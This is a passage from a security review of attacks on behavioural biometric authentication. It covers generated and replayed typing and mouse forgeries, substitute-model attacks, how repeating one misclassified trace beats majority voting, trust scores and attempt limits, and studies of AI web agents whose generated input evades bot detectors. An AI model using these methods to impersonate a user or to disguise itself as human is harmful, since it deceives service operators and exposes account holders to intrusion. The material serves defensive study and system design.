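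They tested the forgeries on a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a convolutional neural network, using data from 10 people in the Balabit dataset and 23 in TWOS. The table shows the share of paths accepted. Ranges cover different versions of the same method.

| Path | Balabit, SVM | Balabit, neural network | TWOS, SVM | TWOS, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 59% | 70% | 70% | 52% |
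| Statistics | 62% | 32% | 39% | 26% |
| Imitation | 38–54% | 55–69% | 38–39% | 39–41% |
| Substitute of a different type | 69–70% | 34–41% | 34–35% | 36–43% |
| Substitute of the same type | 92% | 82% | 67% | 59% |

Tan and colleagues point out that even if a generator copied the victim perfectly, the system would accept its paths only as often as the victim's own. On Balabit, the best imitations nearly reached that limit against the neural network.

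A substitute model can get the attacker past the limit, because the forged path only has to score well, not resemble the victim's movements. When the substitute was of the same type as the real model, the system accepted the forgeries more often than genuine movements in three of the four tests. Guessing the model's type may not have been enough, because in these tests the attacker also had data from the same group of users on whom the real model was trained. The other substitutes were trained on a different dataset.

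The targeted models were also weak, with EERs between 12.5% and 29.2%, and they rejected 30% to 48% of the users' own paths. Better models might resist more of the forgeries. But the attacker achieved these success rates without querying the models, so a limit on failed attempts would not have stopped the attacker from preparing the forgeries.

More recent generators are also designed to fool identity checks. Roy and Dasgupta (2023) report in *A Novel Conditional Wasserstein Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Network* that their method can generate mouse paths accurate enough to fool authentication systems. It trains two competing networks, as Mo and Kumar did for gait.

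For typing, *Conditional Generative Adversarial Network for keystroke presentation attack* describes a similar pair of networks that impersonates an authorised user, whether or not the attacker knows the order of the typed words. In a comparison, *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* gives such an attack a success rate above 60% against identity checks.

### Reusing recorded input

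An attacker who has recordings may not need a generator. *SCRAP* (2020) describes attacks on mouse authentication that compose new input from recorded pieces, and compares them with general adversarial methods, which alter an input to exploit a model's errors. *Adversarial attacks against mouse- and keyboard-based biometric authentication* (López, Solano and colleagues, 2023) extends the comparison to typing and reports success rates of up to 87% for the mouse and 86% for the keyboard. In both papers, which concern identity checks, reused input transferred better from one kind of classifier to another than input made with the general methods.

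In Tan and colleagues' tests on Balabit, paths that the attacker had designed with an SVM fooled the real SVM 92% of the time but the neural network only 40% of the time. This suggests that such paths exploit the decision boundary of one model, which differs from that of another. A recording of the victim, by contrast, contains the habits that every classifier is supposed to accept.

Tan and colleagues propose using this difference as a defence. The server would switch at random between models of different types and compare how often each raises an alarm. On Balabit, the SVM flagged 8% of the paths designed to fool it, while the neural network flagged 66% of them. They flagged 41% and 30% of the user's own movements, respectively. An attacker could respond by designing paths that fool substitute models of both types, but the researchers did not test this. The defence would do little against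 recordings, because each model should flag them about as often as the user's other movements.

Both comparison papers propose countermeasures against reused input, but found it harder to defend against than the general methods. A server can reject an exact copy of an earlier sample, but it would have to detect something wrong at the joins to catch a new combination of recorded pieces.

Training with noise can defend against one of these threats but not the other. Islam and Anam (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense in Behavioral Authentication Systems Through Random Projections*, protected neural networks that recognise people by their voices or their drawing. The user's device compresses each sample with secret random matrices, expands it again and adds the slightly distorted copies to the training data. The defence cut the success rate of adversarial samples from 99% to under 2% for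 voices and, depending on the attack method, from 83% to 1% or 9% for drawing.

The researchers designed those samples to fool the unprotected models. An attacker could make distorted copies with different random matrices and train a substitute on them, which might restore some of the attack's lost success. More importantly, the attacker in this study had already intercepted the users' genuine samples and could have submitted those instead. A system that still recognised its users should have accepted them.

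### Passing as human and passing as Anna

Many studies of synthetic typing and mouse movement try to fool bot detectors, which decide only whether a person produced the input. *BeCAPTCHA-Type* (2023) generated keystrokes using statistics from 100,000 people to train such a detector. It distinguishes bot detection, which models how people in general behave, from authentication, which models what is specific to one user. *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2020) also used synthetic mouse paths to improve bot detection.

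Passing one check is therefore weak evidence of passing the other. A program that types like a typical person may pass as human but fail to pass as Anna. If it instead submits Anna's exact average timing every time, it may pass as Anna, but a bot detector could flag it because the timing never varies.

*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) presents the most capable generators covered here, but tests them only against human-or-bot checks. Its typing model first generates the key presses and releases, including mistakes and corrections, and then their timing. Both stages share a set of random numbers that gives them the same typing style, so the errors of a hesitant typist are paired with suitably hesitant pauses. The model produced the requested text correctly in 99.8% of attempts. A second model generates mouse paths.

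The next table shows how often a detector rated a randomly chosen forgery as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human sample. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Input | Older imitators | New generator, detector trained only on older imitators | New generator, detector trained on its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 99.8–99.9% | 50% | 68% |
| Mouse movement | 99.99% | 49% | 72% |

A detector that catches nearly every forgery of a known kind can therefore be useless against a new kind. Retraining recovers some of the lost performance, but a score of 68% is far too low to judge a visitor on a single typing sample.

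Complete sessions were easier to distinguish from human behaviour than single actions were. Two existing detectors accepted all ten sessions in which an AI agent filled in forms with the generated input, but classifiers trained on the sessions themselves still found differences from people, especially in the timing between actions. For example, people usually pause before clicking and vary more in how quickly they react to a new form field. The generators imitate single actions, so the gaps between them depend on the agent. The size of these differences is uncertain because there were only 11 human sessions, from six people, for comparison.

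*On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* found the same weakness in simpler detectors. Its crudest forgery drew each typing interval at random from a collection of human intervals, and still fooled five classifiers at least 99.8% of the time. Those classifiers had been trained to distinguish human typing from very regular automated typing, and their training data included no careful imitations.

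The paper also reports results for stricter thresholds on how much the rhythm has to vary. One threshold stopped 96.5% of the crudest forgeries but let through 59% of those from a neural network, and it rejected 16% of real people. None of these tests checked whether the rhythm belonged to a particular user.

A detector can also examine how the input arrived. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained models to distinguish people, conventional bots and AI agents. They recorded agents that controlled a browser through a common automation tool, then disguised the agents' movements with generated paths and replays of real human cursor data. The models detected the agents in all 2,299 sessions because the tool left out some events that a physical mouse produces.

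This detection is impressive but narrow. The human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, while the agents filled in forms, read pages and did other tasks. This difference may have made the groups easier to separate. Nilforushan and colleagues avoided the missing events by delivering input through the browser's ordinary route. Such a check can expose a replay of Anna's movements if the attacker delivers it carelessly, but the movements are still hers.

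Other recent work looks for physical signs that a human is present, without checking who it is. *A-Live* (2026) uses a phone's motion sensors to measure tiny involuntary muscle movements, and its tests included a motorised platform that produced artificial ones. *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (2026) studies typing rhythm as a way to detect devices that pose as keyboards and inject keystrokes.

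Recent touch authentication systems add signals that are harder to forge than a swipe's path. *FingerSlid* relies on vibration because its designers consider behavioural features alone too easy to spoof. *BioMoTouch* has an equal error rate of 0.27%, but its reported attacks do not show how it would respond to generated sensor data. Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers should also test attacks that use fully synthetic data.

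### Whether attackers have the data

One might object that attackers rarely have suitable data. Few people other than Anna have typed her password, and public datasets record different text on different equipment. Recordings of Anna herself are even harder to get.

For typing, the first part of this objection is now weak. The datasets behind the Keystroke Verification Challenge contain typing from more than 185,000 people, according to Stragapede and colleagues. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* used 11 public collections with 154,237 sessions in total. The untargeted attack needs only key and letter-pair timings, and such collections contain plenty of these for ordinary words, but fewer for unusual combinations of symbols and capitals. An attacker who wants recordings of the exact password can pay crowd workers to type it, although this reveals the password to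 them.

Differences in equipment are a better reason for doubt. Negi and colleagues collected the untargeted attacker's data with the same web code that had recorded the victims. They did not try that attack on the 51-person dataset, partly because its unknown recording software would probably have produced slightly different timings. Their figure of 30% to 50% therefore applies to an attacker who records typing the same way the system does. The researchers also picked words for each password to supply the letter pairs, so the attack needed some preparation.

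Mouse and touch data are scarcer. The mouse datasets that Tan and colleagues used are too small to represent the population well. Nilforushan and colleagues trained a convincing generator of mouse movements on public recordings, but it imitates people in general. To forge a particular person's movements, an attacker would normally need recordings of that person.

*Spoofing keystroke dynamics authentication through synthetic typing pattern extracted from screen-recorded video* (2022) describes another possible source of typing data besides malware and phone apps: screen recordings. A video of someone's screen shows when each letter appears, but not when the typist releases the key. At 30 frames a second, it times each letter only to within about 33 milliseconds. This would be too coarse to copy a hold time, but it could still reveal the pauses and overall speed of a long piece of typing.

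An attacker who controls Anna's computer through malware may still need to forge her behaviour, because a remote service may use behavioural checks to notice when someone else is operating the computer. In that case, this attacker has the greatest need for a forgery and is also best placed to record how she behaves.

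## Majority voting over several samples

An attacker who can forge one acceptable sample may still fail under majority voting, because more than half of the samples have to pass. How much this hinders the attacker depends on how often a single forgery passes and whether they can reuse the same one.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose each of *n* samples passes with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* of them pass is

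C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples out of *n*. Adding this up for every *k* above *n*/2 gives the chance of winning the vote. With five samples, that means three, four or five passes:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

If the system accepts 80% of Anna's samples, she wins the vote with probability 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277, or about 0.94. An attacker whose forgeries pass 20% of the time wins with probability 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003, or about 0.058.

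This attacker needs five samples on average without a vote, and about 17 batches of five, or 86 samples, with one. A few very unlucky attackers raise that average. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) gives the median number of attempts for attackers who do not learn from earlier ones as −1 / log₂(1 − *p*), rounded up, where *p* is now the chance of success per attempt. By this formula, half of such attackers would get in within 12 batches, or 60 samples.

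| Chance that one sample passes | Three of five | Six of eleven |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (Anna) | 94% | 99% |
| 20% (a poor forger) | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 70% (a good forger) | 84% | 92% |

Voting helps the good forger for the same reason it helps Anna. Both pass on a single sample more than half the time, and voting pushes any pass rate above 50% towards 100% and any rate below 50% towards zero. The good forger has to submit about six samples on average instead of 1.4, but is more likely to be accepted at each decision.

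Some real forgeries pass well over half the time. On the Balabit mouse data, Tan and colleagues' best forgeries passed one classifier 92% of the time, while the users' own movements passed 59% of the time. If the votes were independent, a majority vote over five samples would raise the forgeries' pass rate to 99.5% and the genuine users' rate to only 67%.

Requiring four passes out of five would cut the good forger's chance of being accepted from 84% to 53%, but it would also cut Anna's from 94% to 74%. Voting also doesn't make up for a very large acceptance region. The touch models of 2020 accepted between 23% and 49% of random vectors. If those rates held for every user, a majority vote over five samples would reduce 23% to 8%, but 49% only to 48%.

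### When the votes agree

The formula assumes that samples pass or fail independently, which is false if an attacker submits five copies of one forgery. Most classifiers always give the same answer to the same input, so either all five copies pass or none do, and the chance of winning the vote stays at 0.20. If the attacker tries a new forgery in each batch, success takes five batches on average, or 25 submissions instead of 86. This requires five different forgeries, the same number as without a vote.

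Real samples usually fall between these extremes. Suppose that all five votes agree half of the time and are independent the other half, which gives them a correlation of 0.5. The attacker's chance is then 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.058, or about 0.129, and success takes about 39 samples.

Votes can also agree because of who is typing. A false positive rate of 20% might mean that every impostor passes with one sample in five, or that one impostor in five passes with every sample. Voting cuts the first kind of error to 5.8% but leaves the second, systematic kind at 20%. *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* examined 16 biometric datasets and found that systematic errors are very common. An attacker who benefits from one can escape detection indefinitely.

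Lecture slides from Stanford University describe a 2013 touch system with an equal error rate (EER) of 13% for a single stroke and 1% to 2% for 11 or 12 strokes. If errors were independent, a majority vote over 11 strokes would reduce the 13% to about 0.1%. The system combined the strokes' scores instead of counting votes, which should lose less information, yet its error rate was about ten times higher than 0.1%. This rough comparison also suggests that much of the error was systematic.

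The same limit applies to Anna, since a sore hand or a new keyboard affects all five of her samples together.

Averages also don't show how long an impostor can stay in a session. *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* (2018) compares two ten-minute series of decisions. In one, the impostor is never accepted for more than a minute at a time, while in the other the impostor is accepted for four minutes without interruption. The thesis therefore proposes reporting the longest run of wrong acceptances alongside the usual error rates.

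### What one verdict per batch reveals

With majority voting, an attacker who submits five samples gets one answer instead of five. If the system rejects a set of five different forgeries, the attacker cannot tell whether none, one or two of them passed individually, and so learns little about where to search next. This is why Garcia and colleagues argued that voting gives an attacker less control over the model.

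An attacker can regain most of that control by submitting copies. Finding the edge of the accepted hold times took seven answers, each about a single value. If the attacker fills every batch of five with copies of the value being tested, each verdict is as clear as before, and the search takes 35 submissions instead of seven.

Even if a system refuses copies, attackers with their own account can still learn whether a single sample passes. They already have samples that pass on that account and can easily make some that fail. If they submit two of each, the fifth sample decides the vote. They can't do this on a victim's account until they have found samples that pass, and by then their search is nearly over.

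### Waiting for enough samples

Collecting several samples takes time. At login, a vote over five samples could mean typing the password five times. During a session, the user doesn't notice the collection, but an intruder can use the computer until all the samples are in.

The best-known mouse system with a vote shows how long voting can take. Zheng, Paloski and Wang (2011), in *An efficient user verification system via mouse movements*, recognised people by the angles in their cursor paths. The later journal article, *An Efficient User Verification System Using Angle-Based Mouse Movement Biometrics* (2016), reports that these angles are relatively distinctive and do not depend on the computer. The researchers had detailed data from 30 people and field data from 1,000 more.

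| Kind of movement | EER | How often it occurred | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending in a click | 1.3% | 0.53 a minute | 38 minutes |
| Not ending in a click | 1.9% | 6.58 a minute | 3 minutes |

Both times correspond to about 20 movements. Using movements without clicks makes the system much faster with a small loss of accuracy, but three minutes is still long enough to copy files or send a message.

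The system in the Stanford University slides takes a majority vote among five models, each trained on a different selection of the data, rather than over several samples. Repeating a forgery that one model accepts by accident may not win the vote, because the other models may reject it. But all five learned to recognise the same person from similar data, so they probably share many of their mistakes.

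Other mouse systems show the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. *Intrusion Detection Using Mouse Dynamics* (Antal and Egyed-Zsigmond, 2018) lists two systems by Shen's group. One used 30 minutes of mouse activity and had a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.37% and a false reject rate (FRR) of 1.12%. The other decided in 11.8 seconds and had an FPR of 8.74% and an FRR of 7.69%.

Antal and Egyed-Zsigmond also compared decisions based on one mouse action with decisions based on a set. On the long training sessions of the Balabit dataset, 13 actions were enough to separate users perfectly. On the separate test sessions, a randomly chosen genuine session scored higher than a randomly chosen illegal one only 92% of the time. The much shorter test sessions, which averaged 50 actions and sometimes had only four, may explain part of the gap, and unfamiliar impostors may explain some of the rest.

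Swipes are quicker to collect. In the touch system from the lecture slides, 11 strokes took about 11 seconds when people compared images and 43 seconds when they read text.

### A vote among USB timings

For majority voting, Garcia and colleagues cite *Leveraging USB to Establish Host Identity Using Commodity Devices*, a 2014 paper by Bates, Leonard and colleagues. Their system used a phone to recognise a computer. The phone acted as a newly connected USB device, recorded the timing of the setup messages, then disconnected and started again, about once every two seconds. The researchers turned each recording, or trace, into 152 numbers.

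For each computer, they trained a random forest to judge whether a trace came from that computer or another one. The hardest test used 30 desktop PCs of the same model and nine identical iMacs. Single traces were weak evidence, so the researchers took the more common answer over many traces. They also applied a chi-squared test, which checks whether a split is too uneven to be chance. If *k* of *t* traces get the same answer, the test value is

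(2*k* − *t*)² / *t*

and it has to exceed 3.84 for 95% confidence. With 250 traces, one answer needs at least 141 votes, slightly more than a simple majority. A computer counted as recognised only if the vote was right in all 20 trials, both for its own traces and for those of other machines.

| Computers | Right on a single trace | Traces needed | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 PCs | 60–86% | 150 | 5 minutes |
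| 8 PCs | 68–80% | 250 | 8 minutes |
| 9 PCs | 53–72% | More than 450 | n/a |
| 4 iMacs | 56–64% | 150–450 | 5–15 minutes |
| 5 iMacs | 55–58% | More than 450 | n/a |

The system thus recognised 21 of the 30 PCs, or 70%, and four of the nine iMacs. A majority vote over 250 traces can make a poor classifier reliable. If it classifies 60% of traces correctly and its errors are independent, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. By the same calculation, a forger whose traces pass 60% of the time would almost always be accepted.

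Voting did not help every computer, though. Some PCs for which the forest's accuracy was as high as 72% never passed the test, while others with 60% did. Average accuracy can hide a one-sided error. A model that correctly classifies 95% of other machines' traces but only 45% of the target's has an accuracy of 70%, yet majority voting will nearly always reject the target. Bates and colleagues recognised that more votes cannot correct this bias.

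They also considered attackers who fully control the computer's software. They acknowledged that their system would not detect such an attacker replaying a recording of the right sequence of messages. They suggested having the phone imitate a randomly chosen USB device each time, so that the attacker would have to guess which recording to replay. The conference slides, *Leveraging USB to Establish Host Identity* (Leonard, Bates and colleagues, 2014), list the system's security against altered message timing as "unknown".

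### The attack on the vote

Garcia and colleagues examined that question in 2018. They obtained the system and data for nine computers from its designers and removed two that caused false positives, as the original procedure required. Each attacker owned one of the seven remaining computers, knew the names of all seven and saw only whether each attempt passed. None of the attackers got in by submitting their ordinary traces under another computer's name.

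The simplest attack repeated one of the attacker's own traces until the system had enough samples for a vote. The second altered the attacker's own traces, much like the undirected search of 2021. The third fitted a substitute model to the system's answers and used LIME, an explanation method the same group used again in 2021, to decide which features to change.

| Attack | Attackers who succeeded | Average queries before success | Standard deviation |
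|---|---|---|---|
| One trace repeated | 71% | 57 | 66 |
| Altered traces | 71% | 112 | 42 |
| Altered traces guided by LIME | 57% | 133 | 35 |

Repetition worked because the system depended heavily on variation between traces. The forest wrongly assigns some of an attacker's traces to the victim, but in a typical stream the others outvote them. When the attacker repeats one of the misclassified traces, every vote goes to the victim.

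The paper's table gives a 71% success rate for this, or five of seven attackers, but its text gives 100%. The success rate for the altered traces is also in doubt. According to the text, five of the seven computers were vulnerable and one attacker got into two of them. If each victim fell to only one attacker, four attackers succeeded, or 57%. The exact average of 112.25 queries also fits four attackers but not five, since each attacker's query count is a whole number. The 71% may therefore count victims, although the paper defines it as a share of attackers. With only seven computers, a single success changes the rate by 14 percentage points.

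Each query appears to be a whole stream of traces. At the original recording speed, 57 queries would take almost five hours if each stream contained 150 traces, the smallest number that was enough in 2014. The abstract describes an attack that takes under 100 queries, but only repetition averaged that few.

Repetition took the least effort, but Garcia and colleagues considered it the least useful attack because the system could still recognise the repeated trace as the attacker's own. Altered traces avoided this problem and did not have to look like the victim's. In one successful forgery, far more of the timings were close to zero or two milliseconds than in the victim's real trace. LIME did not help, which the researchers attributed to the small number of features. In their 2021 experiments on the same kind of system, with all nine computers, altered samples could again pass authentication.

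The 2018 paper also tested attacks on three face classifiers trained on 50 people. Between 40% and 100% of attackers impersonated someone with altered images, after about 100 to 150 queries on average. A commercial face recognition service accepted forgeries from 53% to 60% of attackers. Adding artificial faces to the training data protected a support vector machine (SVM) much better than a random forest.

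### Requiring the samples to differ

To counter repetition, Garcia and colleagues propose requiring a minimum amount of variation between the samples in a stream. They call this easy but did not test it.

Such a check would stop exact copies. Its effect on slightly varied copies depends on the size of the accepted region the attacker has found. Suppose a forged hold time of 100 milliseconds passes, and the system requires a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. If the accepted region runs only from 98 to 102 milliseconds, 31% of copies with that much random variation stay inside it, and the attacker wins a vote of five about 18% of the time. If the region runs from 90 to 110 milliseconds, about 95% of the copies stay inside it and the attacker almost always wins.

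The majority rule weakens the check because two of the five samples can fail. Hold times of 100, 100, 100, 90 and 110 milliseconds have a standard deviation of 6.3 milliseconds, well above the minimum, but the three identical samples form a majority if only those three pass. The system would therefore have to compare every pair of samples, not just measure the spread of the whole batch. It would also have to check each feature separately, or an attacker could put all the variation into a feature that the classifier barely uses.

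A strict check can also reject genuine users, because some people type very consistently and some computers record time coarsely. On the machines with a 16-millisecond clock that Tey and colleagues used, two keystrokes by a genuine user could easily get identical hold times. The minimum variation required has to stay below the natural variation of the most consistent user on the coarsest clock, so an attacker can still pass by making only tiny changes.

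Finally, variation between samples is not evidence of identity. An attacker with five different recordings of Anna can supply as much variation as the system requires. With randomised smoothing, the attacker at least cannot leave the variation out, because the system itself makes noisy copies of one sample and votes over them.

### Averaging instead of voting

Zhao and colleagues mention an alternative, averaging several feature vectors. Anna's averages vary less than her single samples, so the threshold can be narrower. This can help even against repetition, although the average of five copies is the same vector again.

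Suppose Anna's hold time for a key averages 100 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 10. The average of five independent hold times has a standard deviation of 4.5. As in the earlier example, other people average 130 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 30. An attacker takes one hold time from a randomly chosen person and submits it five times. The table compares three rules, each set to accept Anna 95% of the time.

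| Rule | Accepted range | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 80–120 ms | 32% |
| Three of five | 87–113 ms | 21% |
| Average of five | 91–109 ms | 14% |

Voting gives some protection here only because the designer used Anna's extra chances to narrow the range for each sample. If the range stays at 80 to 120 milliseconds, voting gives no protection against copies. These figures also assume that Anna's five samples vary independently. If she is slower than usual all afternoon, a narrow range around her average will lock her out.

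A single extreme value affects averaging more than majority voting. If Anna hesitates once and holds a key for 300 milliseconds, majority voting still accepts her if her other four hold times are a normal 100 milliseconds, but averaging rejects her because the average rises to 140. An attacker can also fool a system that averages by submitting hold times of 50 and 150 milliseconds, which would each fail on their own but average to Anna's normal 100. A system that averages should therefore also check that each sample is plausible by itself.

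Researchers have not agreed on one way to combine swipes either. Georgiev, Eberz and Martinovic, in *Techniques for Continuous Touch-Based Authentication*, reviewed the methods in 30 studies and designed experiments to compare the most common ones.

### Running trust scores

A continuous authentication system can keep a trust score that rises with each accepted sample and falls with each rejected one. Suppose the score starts at its maximum of 20, gains one point for each acceptance and loses two for each rejection, and the system locks the session when the score reaches zero. If someone's samples pass with probability *p*, the score changes by an average of 3*p* − 2 points per sample while it is below the maximum.

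Anna, at 80%, gains an average of 0.4 points per sample and will rarely be locked out. The poor forger, at 20%, loses 1.4 points and lasts about 14 samples. The good forger, at 70%, gains 0.1 points and can stay for a long time. With a penalty of three points, the good forger would lose 0.2 points per sample, but Anna's gain would also halve, so the system would lock her out more often.

A trust score lets the system act as soon as the evidence is strong, instead of waiting for a fixed batch of samples. However, someone who sits down at Anna's open session starts with all the trust she has earned, which is why the score needs a maximum. An attacker can defeat a trust score as easily as a vote by replaying one accepted recording again and again, which keeps the score at its maximum.

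A typing system called Spy Hunter also varies how much behaviour it collects. According to *Dynamic Anonymized Evaluation for Behavioral Continuous Authentication* (2019), it needed two to three blocks of typing on average to reach a decision. In a test with 20 people using blocks of 100 characters, it wrongly accepted 5.25% of intruders and rejected 1.25% of genuine users. With blocks of 30 or 50 characters, it accepted no intruders. A test this small is weak evidence that shorter blocks are safer, and the intruders were not trying to imitate anyone.

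### Limits on attempts

Limiting attempts reduces how often an attacker can try, but not the chance that a given forgery passes. The current US rules are in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the guidelines it finalized in July 2025. Those guidelines were still the latest version a year later, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

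After five consecutive failures, the system delays each further attempt by at least 30 seconds. After 50 failures, or 100 if it has a qualifying test for fake samples, it must switch off biometric authentication and offer another method if one is available. An attacker would need at least 22.5 minutes to make the 45 attempts from the sixth to the fiftieth.

These rules count authentication attempts, so a batch of five samples with a single verdict would presumably count as one attempt. The table shows the chance of at least one success against one account.

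| What the attacker submits | Chance per attempt | Within 5 attempts | Within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forged sample | 20% | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| Five independent forgeries, three must pass | 5.8% | 26% | 95% |
| Five copies of one forgery | 20% | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| An attempt at NIST's maximum false match rate | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The limits work well for a system that meets NIST's accuracy requirement but poorly for one that accepts a fifth of forgeries. They are also weaker against an attacker who doesn't care which account they break into. At the false match rate NIST requires, an attacker who made five independent attempts on each of 1,000 accounts would have a 39% chance of opening at least one.

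The attackers in the USB experiment could spread their attempts in this way. Dividing 57 queries evenly among six victims would mean fewer than ten each, enough to trigger the delays but far below the limit of 50. Many of the queries in the altered-trace attack went to the attacker's own account, where a successful login can clear the record of earlier failures. NIST recommends that systems disregard past failures after a success. This helps forgetful users, but it also means that an attacker who makes a few attempts on Anna's account each day, between her own logins, may never reach the limit.

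NIST also recommends checking the integrity of the sensor and its device, which makes injected input easier to detect. Of these measures, this is the most relevant to repetition, because a person cannot produce five identical samples by hand and would have to inject them.

### Attacks on behavioural systems that combine samples

No one appears to have published a test of repeated or deliberately altered samples against a majority vote over typing, swipes or mouse movements. But researchers have tested systems that combine behaviour in similar ways, mostly against people who imitate the victim.

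Khan and colleagues attacked a phone typing system that in effect took a vote over the letter pairs of a password, and a touch system that judged eight swipes together. Imitators with live cues usually fooled both. Their imitation was good enough throughout that combining more samples offered little protection.

Requiring someone to keep passing can work better than a single vote. *Pitfalls in Designing Zero-Effort Deauthentication* (2015) examined a system that logs users out when their input at a computer stops matching the movements of a bracelet on their wrist. A window of activity passes if a large enough share of the interactions in it match, so the system combines evidence like a vote, although it does not recognise personal style. Attackers tried to use the computer while imitating what the victim's hands were doing elsewhere.

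Even when 70% of the interactions had to match, about half of the attackers' windows passed. But an attacker who passes half of the windows will soon fail one. In one test with the strictest setting, the system had logged out every attacker by the seventh window. A more tolerant setting let one attacker stay until the sixteenth window, partly because the victim's slow movements were easy to copy.

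Attackers who chose to copy only part of the victim's keyboard activity passed about 20 percentage points more windows than those who tried to copy all of it. A system that combines only the behaviour it receives lets the attacker leave out the difficult parts.
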